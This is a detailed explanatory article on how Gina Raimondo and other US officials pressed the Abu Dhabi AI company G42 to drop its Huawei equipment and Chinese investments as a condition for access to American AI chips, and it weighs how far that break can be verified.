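# Gina Raimondo's pressure on the UAE and G42 to drop Chinese technology

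## G42, its Chinese partners and the American chips it needed

G42 is an artificial intelligence (AI) and cloud computing company based in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). In 2023 and 2024, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and other American officials pressed it to cut ties with its Chinese suppliers and partners if it wanted American AI technology. G42 said it had sold its Chinese investments and was removing equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. Much of what the public knows about this bargain comes from unnamed officials, and the parties have not published their main agreements.

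### The company and its leaders

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a member of its royal family, founded G42 in 2018, according to The Wire China, a news outlet that covers China's economy. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and Silver Lake, an American private equity firm, own shares. G42 works on data centres, genomics, mapping and software for police forces, among other things. In 2023 one of its businesses, Presight, held contracts with the UAE government, the Maldives police and the capital of Kazakhstan. The Washington Institute, an American think tank on the Middle East, describes G42 as "essentially the execution arm" of a national plan to make the UAE a leading AI nation by 2031.

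The Washington Institute says Tahnoon has chaired G42 since 2021, and Gordon (2023), in *The UAE’s leading AI CEO addresses bombshell New York Times report*, calls him its controlling shareholder. He also heads the state's AI council and MGX, an investment firm that the council, G42 and Mubadala set up in 2024. Because he is also the UAE's security chief, an American official who took him a complaint about G42 was complaining to the company's chairman.

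G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, studied in the United States and rose to chief technology officer of MicroStrategy, a Virginia technology firm. In 2015 he took over Pegasus, a subsidiary of the Emirati surveillance company DarkMatter (unrelated to the Israeli spyware of the same name). Reuters reported in 2019 that DarkMatter had recruited former US National Security Agency operatives to spy on suspected militants, other governments and human rights activists. In November 2023 Xiao confirmed that he had given up his American citizenship for an Emirati one. He was still running G42 in October 2026, when *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026) covered his appearance at a Dubai conference.

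G42 has denied any connection to DarkMatter. But BuzzFeed News' *To Build Its COVID-19 Task Force, Las Vegas Partnered With A Company* reported that the two firms shared some staff, including Xiao. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites reports that G42 absorbed large parts of DarkMatter after a 2019 scandal led to its break-up.

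G42's link to ToTok, a messaging app with millions of downloads, is easier to document. In December 2019 the New York Times reported that the Emirati government was using the app to spy on its users. Google and Apple removed it from their app stores. BuzzFeed News found that G42 was ToTok's only registered shareholder. ToTok executives said the app used technology from Beijing Yeecall, a Chinese firm founded by two former Huawei executives. This history helps explain why American intelligence took an interest in G42. By late 2023 the CIA had drawn up a secret profile of Xiao, according to The Decoder's summary of a New York Times report.

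### Why G42 needed American chips, and American permission

Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of GPUs, specialised processors made mostly by the American company Nvidia. Huawei could sell G42 servers, but Chinese industry could not replace Nvidia. CSIS explains that US export controls limited both the quality and the number of AI chips Chinese firms could make, and G42 needed good chips in large numbers for the data centres it planned. G42 also became the largest customer of Cerebras, a Californian maker of AI chips, and later signed up Qualcomm as a supplier. US export controls apply to both of those companies too, so G42 still depended on Washington. Emirati officials repeatedly told CSIS researchers that they were willing to break with China in AI mainly because they believed America had the technological lead.

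On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The controls did not initially affect the UAE, but the US extended them to the Gulf the following summer. In a filing dated 28 August 2023, Nvidia disclosed that the government now required additional licences to export some of its A100 and H100 chips, then its leading AI processors, to certain customers and regions. Arab News' *US curbs AI chip exports from Nvidia to some Middle East countries* noted that Nvidia did not name the countries. Officials did not explain the restriction, and the South China Morning Post reported at the time that it was unclear what risk exports to the Middle East posed.

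Within two months, on 17 October 2023, BIS announced a general rule, according to *US expands October 7 2022 export controls restrictions on advanced computing* (2023), a client note by the law firm Covington. The rule took effect on 17 November. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), as the rule was titled, extended the chip licensing requirement to most countries in three of BIS's country groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5. The UAE was in D:4, the group for countries that raise missile-technology concerns, until BIS removed it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The group also included Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen, and one Emirati official complained to the CSIS researchers about being "grouped with our crazy neighbors".

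BIS would presume approval for exports to destinations outside Macau and country group D:5, which includes China, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. G42 qualified for this presumption because its headquarters were in Abu Dhabi, but it still needed a licence. From November 2023 the Commerce Department had to approve chips that G42 could previously have bought without asking, and its power to delay approval or attach conditions gave the United States most of its leverage.

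The US also had a much harsher instrument, the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence. The requirement applies whenever a listed organisation is the purchaser, an intermediary or the end user, and it covers transfers within a country as well as exports to it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which maintains the list, licence applications usually face a presumption of denial. A listing would probably have changed the default decision on applications involving G42 from approval to denial. It could also have restricted much more than AI chips, since many entries cover everything subject to US export rules, although some are narrower.

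In January 2024, a House committee wrote to Raimondo asking her to consider adding G42 and its affiliates to the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) tells American companies that they may still deal with listed organisations, but that any such transaction carries a "Red Flag" and calls for caution. G42 could hardly have ignored that warning, because its growth depended on Microsoft, OpenAI and American chipmakers.

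### Partners in both countries

In 2023 G42 had deep business ties in China. *'We cannot work with both sides'* (Confino, 2023) reports that Huawei had supplied servers and other equipment for its data centres. Talal Al Kaissi, a senior G42 executive, acknowledged to the New York Times that November a "legacy technology supplier, which included Chinese hardware". Xiao had dealt with Huawei before G42 existed, when his former company, Pegasus, agreed in 2017 to develop smart-city and public-safety technology with it.

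The Wire China found two G42 subsidiaries in Chinese corporate records, one in Shanghai and one in Beijing. Zhang Xiaoping, G42's chief investment officer, ran both. He had previously been chief operating officer of Yitu, a Chinese AI company that the United States sanctioned in 2019 over its alleged role in the surveillance of Uyghurs. G42's $10 billion investment fund, 42XFund, had a Shanghai office led by a former executive of the online retailer JD.com. The fund held a stake of about $100 million in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and had also invested in a JD.com subsidiary.

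G42's medical ties with Chinese companies began during the pandemic. It ran a Covid vaccine trial with the state-owned drug maker Sinopharm in 2020, and the two then formed a joint venture to manufacture the vaccine for the Middle East. G42 also built a Covid testing laboratory in Abu Dhabi with BGI, a genetics company from Shenzhen. In March 2023 G42 and BGI partnered again, on a programme to map the genomes of Emirati citizens, according to the Washington Institute. That same month BIS put BGI subsidiaries on the Entity List.

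G42 was adding American partners just as quickly. Microsoft signed an agreement with it in April 2023 on the "digital transformation" of the UAE. G42 and Cerebras unveiled an AI supercomputer that cost about $100 million. Dell also worked with G42. On 18 October 2023, one day after BIS announced the new chip rule, OpenAI said it would let G42 deploy its technology in the UAE and the wider region.

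It was not unusual for an Emirati company to have Chinese or American partners, since China is the UAE's largest trading partner and the United States is its main source of advanced technology, but American officials objected to G42 having both. G42's ByteDance shares were a passive investment that gave it no obvious way to pass anything to China. The Huawei equipment was a greater concern because it was in G42's data centres, and G42 wanted to host American AI.

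### The two leaks that officials feared

One fear was that American technology would reach Chinese companies through G42, even if no one smuggled a chip. A Chinese firm could rent computing time in Abu Dhabi remotely and get much of the benefit of AI processors it could not legally import. Huawei equipment on the same network might also let Huawei spy on American software. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2024) argued that Huawei could obtain advanced hardware and cloud services through partners like G42, which would undermine the existing controls on Huawei. AFP's *UAE tech firm pushes back on concerns over China ties* (2024) reported that G42 "categorically denies" the committee's allegations about its links to the Chinese state and military.

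Xiao said publicly that G42 kept its partners' data "safe and sound". But at a conference in Abu Dhabi in November 2023, he conceded that once data or models reach a client, "you don't have that type of control anymore", which bears directly on the American worry. The public record at that time showed many relationships through which American chips or models could have leaked to China, but no confirmed case of any getting there through G42.

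Officials also feared that Americans' genetic data would reach China, largely because of one episode. In the spring of 2020, when the United States was short of Covid tests, the UAE and G42 donated 250,000 Chinese-made test kits to Nevada and proposed a laboratory like the one G42 and BGI had built in Abu Dhabi. The Associated Press obtained the state's correspondence and reported on it in *Nevada warned not to use Chinese COVID tests*, published by the Las Vegas Review-Journal. On 20 April, a Department of Homeland Security attaché in Abu Dhabi warned Nevada about patient privacy and about G42's relationship with BGI and the Chinese government. The governor's office told the hospital that was using the tests to stop the same day, and the state turned down the laboratory.

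This is weak evidence of a leak. The hospital told the Associated Press that it had never used the 250,000 kits because they did not work with its system. It did use 20,000 specimen collection kits that G42 had offered. BGI said that G42 had made the donation without its knowledge and that it had no access to patient samples or data. US intelligence agencies had warned that a foreign power could mine test samples for medical histories and genetic traits, but had offered no public evidence. Washington was already warning Gulf governments about BGI's testing work in 2020, according to the South China Morning Post, three years before the public dispute over G42's access to Nvidia processors.

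### The missile intelligence of 2022

American officials were also weighing non-public information. On 25 October 2025 the Financial Times reported that US intelligence agencies had learned in 2022 of technology passing from G42 to Huawei, and that China had used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The technology included software to optimise the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's summary, *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*. American officials believed the longer range would give Chinese pilots more time to target US aircraft in a war over Taiwan.

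According to *Big Expose* (2025), an article on the Indian news site India.com, the report drew on six people familiar with the matter, only two of whom named Huawei as the recipient. Nobody has published the underlying intelligence. *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that favours tighter controls on exports to the Gulf, still calls G42's involvement unconfirmed.

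Even if the transfer took place as described, the UAE may not have broken any law, because the software may have had civilian as well as military uses. American officials also disagreed about whether G42 knew that the technology would help the Chinese military. G42 rejected the whole account as "false and defamatory allegations" from sources "with questionable motive and intent", as quoted in The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025).

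Some later accounts make a stronger claim. Senate Banking Democrats' *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan 2026 report on the Trump family's dealings with the UAE, says G42 reportedly provided "U.S. technology" for the missiles. The accounts in Middle East Eye, The Week and the FDD brief do not trace the software to an American supplier. The difference matters because, if the software was G42's own, sharing it would show at most that the company was willing to give Huawei sensitive technology, not that it had leaked another company's. That may still have been enough to worry officials deciding whether to send G42 Nvidia chips. "Intel was flashing red," a former US official told the Financial Times. According to The Week, the information set off a fierce debate in Washington over whether to work more closely with the UAE on condition that it stop working with China.

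## How Raimondo and other US officials pressed G42

American officials pressed G42 in private for most of 2023. The public learned of it on 27 November, when the New York Times published *Inside U.S. Efforts to Untangle an A.I. Giant's Ties to China* (2023), by Mark Mazzetti and Edward Wong. They attributed their account to a dozen unnamed people familiar with the discussions. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal published an investigation of the CIA's part in the campaign. Official statements from the time contain almost no hint of the pressure or the CIA's role.

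### The talks of 2023

Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS for Raimondo, delivered the earliest reported ultimatum. In the spring of 2023, he told Sheikh Tahnoon in Abu Dhabi that the Emirates would have to choose between American and Chinese technology, according to *How the CIA decided whether to allow the Emirates to acquire American*, the Belarusian news outlet Nasha Niva's summary of the Wall Street Journal investigation.

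Tahnoon visited the White House on 2 June. According to the New York Times, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, brought up G42 at the meeting because American officials believed the company was hiding the extent of its work with China. The White House's *Joint Statement Following the Meeting Between National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2023) does not mention G42, but lists "the importance of building trusted technology ecosystems" among the many subjects the two men discussed. According to Nasha Niva's summary, the Americans also gave Tahnoon a list of demands that month, including an independent audit to confirm that G42 had broken with its Chinese partners, and he accepted them. He told Raimondo that the UAE saw AI as the foundation of its economy after oil.

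Other US officials also urged the Emiratis to cut G42's Chinese ties. *US intelligence probes G42, Abu Dhabi's AI powerhouse and OpenAI partner*, The Decoder's summary of the New York Times report, names CIA director William Burns and Tarun Chhabra, the senior technology official on the National Security Council (NSC), alongside Raimondo. American officials raised the possibility of sanctions against G42, but the report did not identify who did so or what kind of sanctions they had in mind.

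Kathleen Waters, an NSC spokeswoman, told the New York Times on the record that the White House had made clear to the Emiratis its "strong concerns" about China acquiring sensitive American technology and data, and that it welcomed "progress to date". She would not discuss G42, so her statement confirms pressure on the UAE but not the threat against the company. American officials do not seem to have shared their worries with all of G42's partners. Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chipmaker Cerebras, said nobody in government had raised them with his firm.

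Sullivan met Tahnoon again in Abu Dhabi on 15 December. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2023) again does not mention G42, but lists "future investments in advanced technology" among the topics.

By then, officials in the administration disagreed about whether G42 was keeping its word. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*, another summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says Estevez toured the company's headquarters and left satisfied. Others were less sure, and the White House asked the CIA to make its own assessment. Burns sent Jonny Gannon, a veteran officer, to run the agency's station in Abu Dhabi. According to the Jerusalem Post, Gannon's job at first was to collect intelligence on G42, but it grew to include telling the Emiratis what Washington expected before it would let the company have sensitive technology.

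Nasha Niva reports that when intelligence contradicted Peng Xiao's assurances, Gannon informally told Peng or the Emirati authorities, and the problems soon disappeared. This may have fixed real problems quickly, but it also showed G42 which of its dealings American intelligence could see, which would have helped a company that wanted to hide something. Gannon later briefed Raimondo, among others. NSC officials who favoured working with the UAE generally distrusted the CIA analysts' assessments and called Gannon for his personal opinion instead.

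### The unpublished understanding with BIS

On 16 April 2024, as Microsoft announced its investment, Bloomberg reported that G42 had reached an understanding with BIS the year before. According to Bloomberg Law's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024), unnamed people familiar with the talks said that G42 had agreed to reduce its presence in China or face "potentially punitive measures". Xiao took part in the negotiations.

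Tsai and Chen, citing Bloomberg, report in *UAE's G42 chooses US over China for Nvidia chips* that BIS officials visiting in the summer of 2023 told the Emiratis to pick a side, and that the NSC approved the arrangement that followed. This may be the ultimatum that the Wall Street Journal dates to the spring, or a second one.

Nobody has published the text of the understanding, and the parties may never have written it down. The public therefore does not know which Chinese ties G42 had to give up, by what date, or how BIS would check. The "punitive measures" are also vague. The most likely candidate is the Entity List, since Nasha Niva says Washington discussed putting G42 on the Commerce Department's blacklist.

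It is also unclear what BIS offered in return. According to Tsai and Chen, G42 would get the American technology it needed, including Nvidia chips. A Republican aide on the House Foreign Affairs Committee told Politico that security hawks worried Raimondo had already promised G42 export licences, perhaps without other agencies' support. The article, *Commerce-backed deal with Emirati AI giant sets off alarm bells in Congress* (2024), quotes an unnamed Commerce staffer who called this "incorrect" and said it reflected a misunderstanding of how export controls work. Three news organisations have reported the threat, each from its own sources, but there is much less evidence of a firm promise. Everything the sources describe is also consistent with a general expectation that licences would follow good behaviour.

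### The letter from Congress

On 3 January 2024 Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Raimondo about G42. He was the only member to sign the letter, though news reports often attribute it to the bipartisan committee. He asked her department to examine whether G42 and 13 subsidiaries and affiliates belonged on the Entity List. The 13 included the surveillance business Presight, G42's Shanghai investment company, the messaging firm Yeecall and five companies with DarkMatter in their names.

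Gallagher mainly alleged that Xiao belonged to a network of Emirati and Chinese companies that "materially support" China's military and its human rights abuses. He warned that American hardware and software could pass from G42 to its Chinese affiliates, and that G42's computing capacity could help BGI exploit data it had collected from Americans. He also wanted BIS to investigate G42's academic connections through Petuum, an American AI laboratory linked to Carnegie Mellon University, and an AI university in Abu Dhabi.

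Gallagher's evidence came from press reports, a Georgetown University research paper and documents that the committee has not released. He did not identify a specific transfer to China through G42. In *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on AI Firm Ties to PRC Military* (2024), the press office of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party said that a scientist linked to G42 "stole" American military-funded research from a California university. Gallagher did not use that word in the letter itself. He wrote that the scientist had done such research while taking part in a Chinese talent programme.

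Gallagher gave Raimondo until 2 February to explain in detail why any company he had named should not be on the Commerce Department's list. The department has not published a reply, and it did not add G42 to the list. G42 responded that it worked within "strict compliance and ethical boundaries". The Washington Institute pointed out that G42 did not define this phrase.

The letter may have sped up G42's sale of its Chinese investments, which the company announced in February. But the reported understanding with BIS came before the letter, and Xiao had already said in December that G42 could not work with both sides. The letter also gave the administration a visible threat to point to, and the Washington Institute argues that pressure from Congress and the White House worked well together, whether or not anyone had coordinated it.

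### Raimondo's own part

Raimondo spoke publicly about the campaign when Microsoft announced its investment that April. She told the New York Times that in emerging technology, "you cannot be both in China's camp and our camp". The paper's report, which Deccan Herald ran in India as *Microsoft makes high-stakes play in tech cold war with Emirates AI deal*, says she travelled to the UAE twice to discuss security arrangements for this and other partnerships.

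One of those trips was in October 2023. The National's *President Sheikh Mohamed receives US Secretary of Commerce* (2023) reports that she met the UAE's president in Abu Dhabi on 12 October, with Tahnoon present. Five days later her department announced its general chip-licensing rule. The date of the other trip is unclear. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Minister of State for Foreign Trade* describes a conversation in Abu Dhabi about trade, clean energy and "advanced technology", but does not mention G42.

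Accounts differ on how responsible Raimondo was for the Microsoft deal. Axios' *U.S., Microsoft elbow China's AI in Gulf* (2024) said that she "partly brokered" it, while the New York Times wrote that the Biden administration "largely orchestrated" it. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Invests $1.5 Billion in UAE's G42, Will Get Board Seat* (2024) that the company had received "strong encouragement" from the US government.

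The Republican aide told Politico that Commerce had described the deal to Congress as purely commercial, while Microsoft had told Congress it was Raimondo's "brainchild". This account is second-hand and comes from the staff of a committee whose chairman was critical of the deal, so it is weak evidence. A Commerce spokesperson said the department's authority extended only to export controls. An unnamed senior official said the White House had encouraged several American firms to look for opportunities in the UAE but did not vet their contracts.

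Raimondo's own account falls between these versions. She told the New York Times that the administration had been "extensively briefed" and was "comfortable" with the agreement. She is on record as having negotiated over security and endorsed the result, but nothing she has said shows that she designed the deal. Senator Marco Rubio, then the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, nonetheless held her responsible, accusing her department of pushing American companies into deals that might endanger national security.

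Raimondo has made no known public statement about G42 since leaving office in January 2025. In a later interview, McKinsey's *Gina Raimondo on bolstering US competitiveness*, she discusses tariffs, government investment in companies, and the benefits and risks of AI.

### Why the administration chose to bargain

The administration offered G42 a way to qualify for American technology, though it could have blacklisted the company. The New York Times reported that the idea went back to White House meetings in 2023, where security aides asked technology executives how to encourage business deals with foreign firms that China was also courting.

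Chhabra publicly defended the policy on 24 June 2024 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy institute. Lim (2024), in *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft's investment*, reports that he called Microsoft's partnership with G42 a "positive development" because it pushed out Huawei. Chhabra said that Washington wanted "trusted digital infrastructure" in countries where the United States had a large military or economic presence. Gulf governments believed strongly in the future of AI and wanted the best technology, so the United States was watching how they would protect that technology.

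His argument holds for G42's own systems but not for the UAE as a whole, because pressure on one company could not remove Huawei from the country's phone networks. The Emirati telecoms company Etisalat had hired Huawei in 2019 to build 5G towers, and the Washington Institute counted several new Emirati deals with Huawei in 2023 and another in February 2024.

Supporters also argued that shutting the UAE out would push it towards China. Soliman (2024) makes this case in *China, the US, and the battle for Middle Eastern technology*, noting that Chinese companies sold critical technologies more cheaply and were more willing to share intellectual property. The danger was probably greater for cloud services and telecoms equipment than for advanced AI chips, for which China had no equivalent. A blacklisting would also have directly offended the Emirati leadership. The Washington Institute judged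 that targeting the whole of G42 was a "nonstarter", given the company's place in the national AI plan and its closeness to the ruling family.

Some officials remained unconvinced. In June 2024 Tahnoon spent three days in Washington with Xiao in his delegation and met both Raimondo and Sullivan, according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE National Security Advisor H.H. Sheikh Tahnoon Visits Washington* (2024). The Wall Street Journal investigation describes a gathering at Tahnoon's Virginia estate during the trip, where Xiao warned that the Chinese company DeepSeek could soon threaten America's lead in AI unless the United States worked with G42. The American officials began arguing with one another about this while the Emiratis looked on, according to Nasha Niva.

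### Pressure or commercial strategy?

G42 disputes that Washington forced it to turn away from China. In *UAE's G42 to Pare Back China Presence*, Asharq Al-Awsat quotes the company as saying that its commercial strategy since 2022 has been to align with American partners and "not to engage with Chinese companies". A spokesperson said that geopolitics affects every international company, and that G42 reduced its Chinese contacts because it wanted to work with leading American and European technology firms.

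Some of the timing supports this. Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, told the New York Times that G42 began talks with Microsoft about replacing its technology infrastructure in late 2022, months before Estevez's reported ultimatum. G42 also had good business reasons to want American chips, regardless of what US officials said.

But G42 was still adding Chinese ties in early 2023, even though it wanted American suppliers. It bought its ByteDance shares then, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the New York Times, and its genome partnership with BGI dates from that March. Neither fits a strategy, already in force, of not engaging with Chinese companies. Xiao's explanation also suggests that G42 was responding to an outside condition. In a remark that Soliman quotes, he said that to deepen G42's relationship with American partners, "we simply cannot do much more with" the Chinese ones.

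The two explanations overlap, because leaving China made commercial sense once American export controls made G42's supply of advanced chips depend on Washington's approval. G42 was probably moving towards American technology before the ultimatums of 2023, but its purchases that year suggest that it meant to keep its Chinese partners as well, until American officials told it that it could not.

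## What G42 gave up, and how far the break can be checked

G42 made two main concessions, one on its Chinese hardware and one on its Chinese investments. There is good evidence that it removed Huawei equipment, but not that it removed all of it. Its break with the investments is more doubtful, because the fund that held them passed to another firm that Sheikh Tahnoon oversees.

### Huawei equipment

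Xiao announced the change in hardware in a December 2023 interview with the Financial Times. Al-Monitor reported that G42 would phase out Chinese equipment to keep its access to American-made chips. Xiao also cited quality, saying of Chinese AI companies that "they're not leaders in this domain". Confino describes the policy as phasing out purchases from Huawei, which is a smaller promise than removing servers already in use.

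G42 does seem to have gone further than that. In October 2024 one of its representatives told researchers from CSIS and other American institutes that the company was scrapping Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion, some of it from Huawei. But a G42 representative admitted that a sizable portion had already lost much of its value by the time the company removed it. The figure may therefore be what G42 originally paid, in which case G42 gave up less than it suggests. G42 had also been discussing new infrastructure with Microsoft since late 2022, so it might have retired some of these machines anyway.

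Microsoft officials told researchers for a CSIS paper that Microsoft staff had visited G42 facilities and seen workers removing and discarding Huawei equipment. This is the best public evidence for the removal, since it comes from eyewitnesses outside G42. But Microsoft was not neutral, because it had a stake in G42 and needed Washington's permission to ship chips to the UAE. Seeing some equipment removed also does not establish that none remained. Khazna, G42's data-centre subsidiary, reportedly had 24 centres in the UAE, and the paper does not say how many sites Microsoft's staff visited.

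The removal was slow. In late June 2024, more than six months after Xiao's announcement, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council still described G42 as "working very closely with Huawei". He said it would take time to move away from "an untrusted vendor", according to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral republished.

According to the same report, G42 had hired an outside auditor to check whether it was keeping its promise to remove Chinese gear from its supply chains. Some American officials worried that the large fee G42 was paying created a conflict of interest. Companies ordinarily pay their own auditors, so the fee alone does not discredit the audit. The bigger problem for outsiders is that neither the auditor's findings nor the terms it was checking are public.

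### The Chinese shareholdings

42XFund had recently invested in some of the Chinese companies it later said it had left. It bought its ByteDance shares from existing investors at a price that valued the company at $220 billion, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UAE’s AI firm buys into ByteDance at US$220bil value* (2023), which cites Bloomberg. In March 2023 it joined a $300 million funding round for Jingdong Industrials, JD.com's supply-chain subsidiary, according to a draft listing document on the website of the Hong Kong stock exchange (HKEX).

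Two of G42's other holdings, xFusion and the smartphone maker Honor, used to belong to Huawei. The Mainstream (2026) reports that xFusion, which sells computing infrastructure, was part of Huawei until 2021 and that its shareholders include investment arms of the state telecoms companies China Telecom and China Mobile.

G42 and its fund announced in February 2024 that they were leaving China, through the Financial Times' *Abu Dhabi AI group G42 sells its China stakes to appease US* and Bloomberg's *Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence* (2024). Two more accounts followed later that year, and the four are hard to reconcile.

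| Date of the account | Who gave it | What they said about the stakes |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 42XFund, to the Financial Times | The fund had "divested from all its investments in China" |
| February 2024 | Peng Xiao, to Bloomberg | All of G42's Chinese investments were "already divested" |
| July 2024 | Unnamed people, to Bloomberg | Lunate, another Abu Dhabi investment firm, now managed 42XFund, which had stakes in units of ByteDance and JD.com |
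| October 2024 | A senior G42 representative, to CSIS | G42 had "willingly" divested from ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023 |

The fund's statement is the hardest to reconcile with Bloomberg's July report. If 42XFund had sold all its Chinese holdings by February, it could not still have held shares in units of ByteDance and JD.com five months later. Bloomberg's sources may have been describing an old portfolio. Or G42 may have counted handing over the whole fund, Chinese shares included, as divestment. Xiao's statement about G42 would then be literally true, but the fund's statement about itself would still be false.

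G42 has not released the details needed to verify the sell-off. 42XFund would not discuss individual deals or the total size of its Chinese holdings. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the Financial Times that the sell-off included the ByteDance shares, but its report does not name a buyer.

The November date is also odd. On 7 December 2023, Confino still listed the ByteDance shares among G42's holdings, and Mike Gallagher's letter to Raimondo followed in January. G42 had good reason to publicise a completed sale during those weeks, yet the news came out only in February. According to Export Compliance Daily's *UAE Firm Sells Chinese Investment Amid US Pressure*, Gallagher then said he was glad to see G42 "reduce its investment exposure to Chinese companies".

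Xiao was less definite about G42's offices in China. He told Bloomberg that, with the investments gone, G42 had "no need anymore for any physical China presence", which does not confirm that the offices had closed. 42XFund was headquartered in Shanghai, according to EnterpriseAM, a Middle Eastern business news service.

### The transfer to Lunate

Bloomberg traced the ownership of both Lunate and G42 to Tahnoon. Lunate is a unit of International Holding Company, a listed Abu Dhabi conglomerate that he chairs. His private investment firm, Royal Group, owns most of that conglomerate and is also G42's parent company. The Circuit's *Lunate aims at AI + Aramco mulls asset sale* also links him to two of Lunate's largest backers, the sovereign wealth fund ADQ and Chimera Investment.

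If G42's ByteDance shares went to Lunate, Tahnoon kept a financial interest in them that a sale to an unrelated buyer would have ended, and he remained chairman of G42. He could also move the shares back more easily than he could repurchase them from a stranger. The transfer therefore did little for American officials who wanted G42's controlling shareholder to have less at stake in China.

Moving the fund out of G42 may have done more to reassure officials who mainly worried that chips or AI models would leak. The shares were no obvious channel for a leak, but the move at least separated the Chinese investments from the company that wanted to host American technology. Lunate planned to hire a small team to help manage the fund, which suggests that the change was more than a change of name.

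Outsiders don't have the terms of G42's understanding with BIS, so they cannot tell whether the transfer broke it, though Bloomberg reported that the transfer raised questions about the spirit of the deal. G42 referred Bloomberg's questions to 42XFund, which did not reply. Lunate declined to comment, and the UAE government did not respond.

### The CSIS visit

The CSIS paper is the most detailed public account of the break written by outsiders. It grew out of an October 2024 trip to the UAE by a group of American technology and security scholars. Its four authors came from CSIS, the RAND research institute and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They arranged some meetings through their own contacts and others with help from the UAE embassy in Washington, which also suggested people to see. The group could decline those suggestions.

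The UAE government paid for some members' travel and accommodation, though not for RAND's participants. According to the paper, the government did not fund the research or have any input into the text before publication.

The researchers privately interviewed senior Emirati officials and executives of G42 and Microsoft, and also spoke to American and allied officials. They toured one 21-megawatt data centre that G42 and Khazna had built for Microsoft. The interviews were a good way to learn what the Emiratis intended, but they were unlikely to reveal leftover Huawei servers, and so was a tour of a building made for Microsoft. The researchers wrote that they could not fully verify G42's claims about its security controls.

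They concluded that G42's actions "demonstrate company-level separation from Chinese technology in AI". They were harsher about the investments, calling the transfer to Lunate "more of a reorganization than true divestment".

They were also suspicious because China had not publicly objected to G42 removing Chinese equipment, though it had retaliated when other countries did so. They thought this might point to a quiet agreement between the Chinese and UAE governments, but that is speculation. China may simply have decided that one company's servers were not worth a quarrel with a country whose non-oil trade with it came to $82 billion in 2023, by the UAE's estimate.

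The paper also cites a fund Lunate offers, which tracks Chinese and Hong Kong shares and has large holdings in Alibaba, Meituan and Xiaomi. This shows that Lunate has no objection to Chinese technology companies, but it does not help establish what happened to 42XFund's stakes.

A Microsoft executive told the researchers that G42 might soon find it technically too difficult to return to Huawei, because moving between cloud systems is costly. The researchers doubted this, since companies as rich as G42 can hire engineers to make the switch, and G42 was already designing its software to run on several makers' chips. They thought China's shortage of advanced chips was a stronger barrier, but only while it lasted. Huawei had not given up on the market, and was a top sponsor of GITEX, the UAE's main technology fair, in the month of the visit.

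### Chinese ties outside G42

Emirati officials were open that the country's break with China was only partial. One told the CSIS researchers that decoupling applied to sensitive technology, "in that isolated part of our economy". A government strategist called a complete break "anathema". Another official said American export rules were clear about individual companies but not about countries, so the government hesitated to go further until Washington explained what the UAE would get in return.

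The telecoms company e&, formerly Etisalat, is the clearest example of a company the break did not cover. The state-owned company launched a 5G cloud platform with Huawei in March 2022, months after launching a similar one with Microsoft. In February 2024, the month G42 announced its exit from Chinese investments, e& signed a new memorandum with Huawei on energy-efficient networks and data centres.

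e& was also G42's partner in Khazna, which builds Microsoft's data centres in the UAE, and owned 40 percent of it as of 2021. Removing Huawei from G42 did not end Huawei's work for e&. The shared ownership does not mean that Microsoft's data centres contain Huawei equipment, and CSIS found it unclear whether Huawei's work for e& could affect American-run data centres at all.

Selling shares and scrapping servers would not end G42's medical contracts, such as its genome partnership with BGI. G42's healthcare company, M42, had collected about 700,000 DNA samples for the Emirati genome project by the time of the CSIS visit. UAE law generally requires companies to store and process such data inside the country, and G42 executives said the project already used a great deal of the company's data-centre capacity. It is unclear what part, if any, BGI still had in the work.

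### Doubts in Washington

American officials had a recent reason to be wary of Emirati assurances. In 2021 they revealed that China was building what they believed was a military facility at Khalifa Port in Abu Dhabi, a few miles from American forces. The UAE said it had stopped the work and insisted that the site was civilian, but the Washington Institute wrote in 2024 that the project's status remained sensitive. The institute welcomed G42's divestment but recommended monitoring the company continuously.

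By July 2024, Pentagon officials doubted that G42 would break with China entirely, according to the Bloomberg report in TechCentral. The Pentagon, the Commerce Department and G42 all declined to comment. Asked in June how the United States would enforce such agreements, Chhabra said it would "vary by context", and that the government might use diplomacy or rely on an American supplier that wanted its own assurances to stay on good terms with Washington. For G42, that supplier would be Microsoft, which also had a commercial interest in the partnership going ahead.

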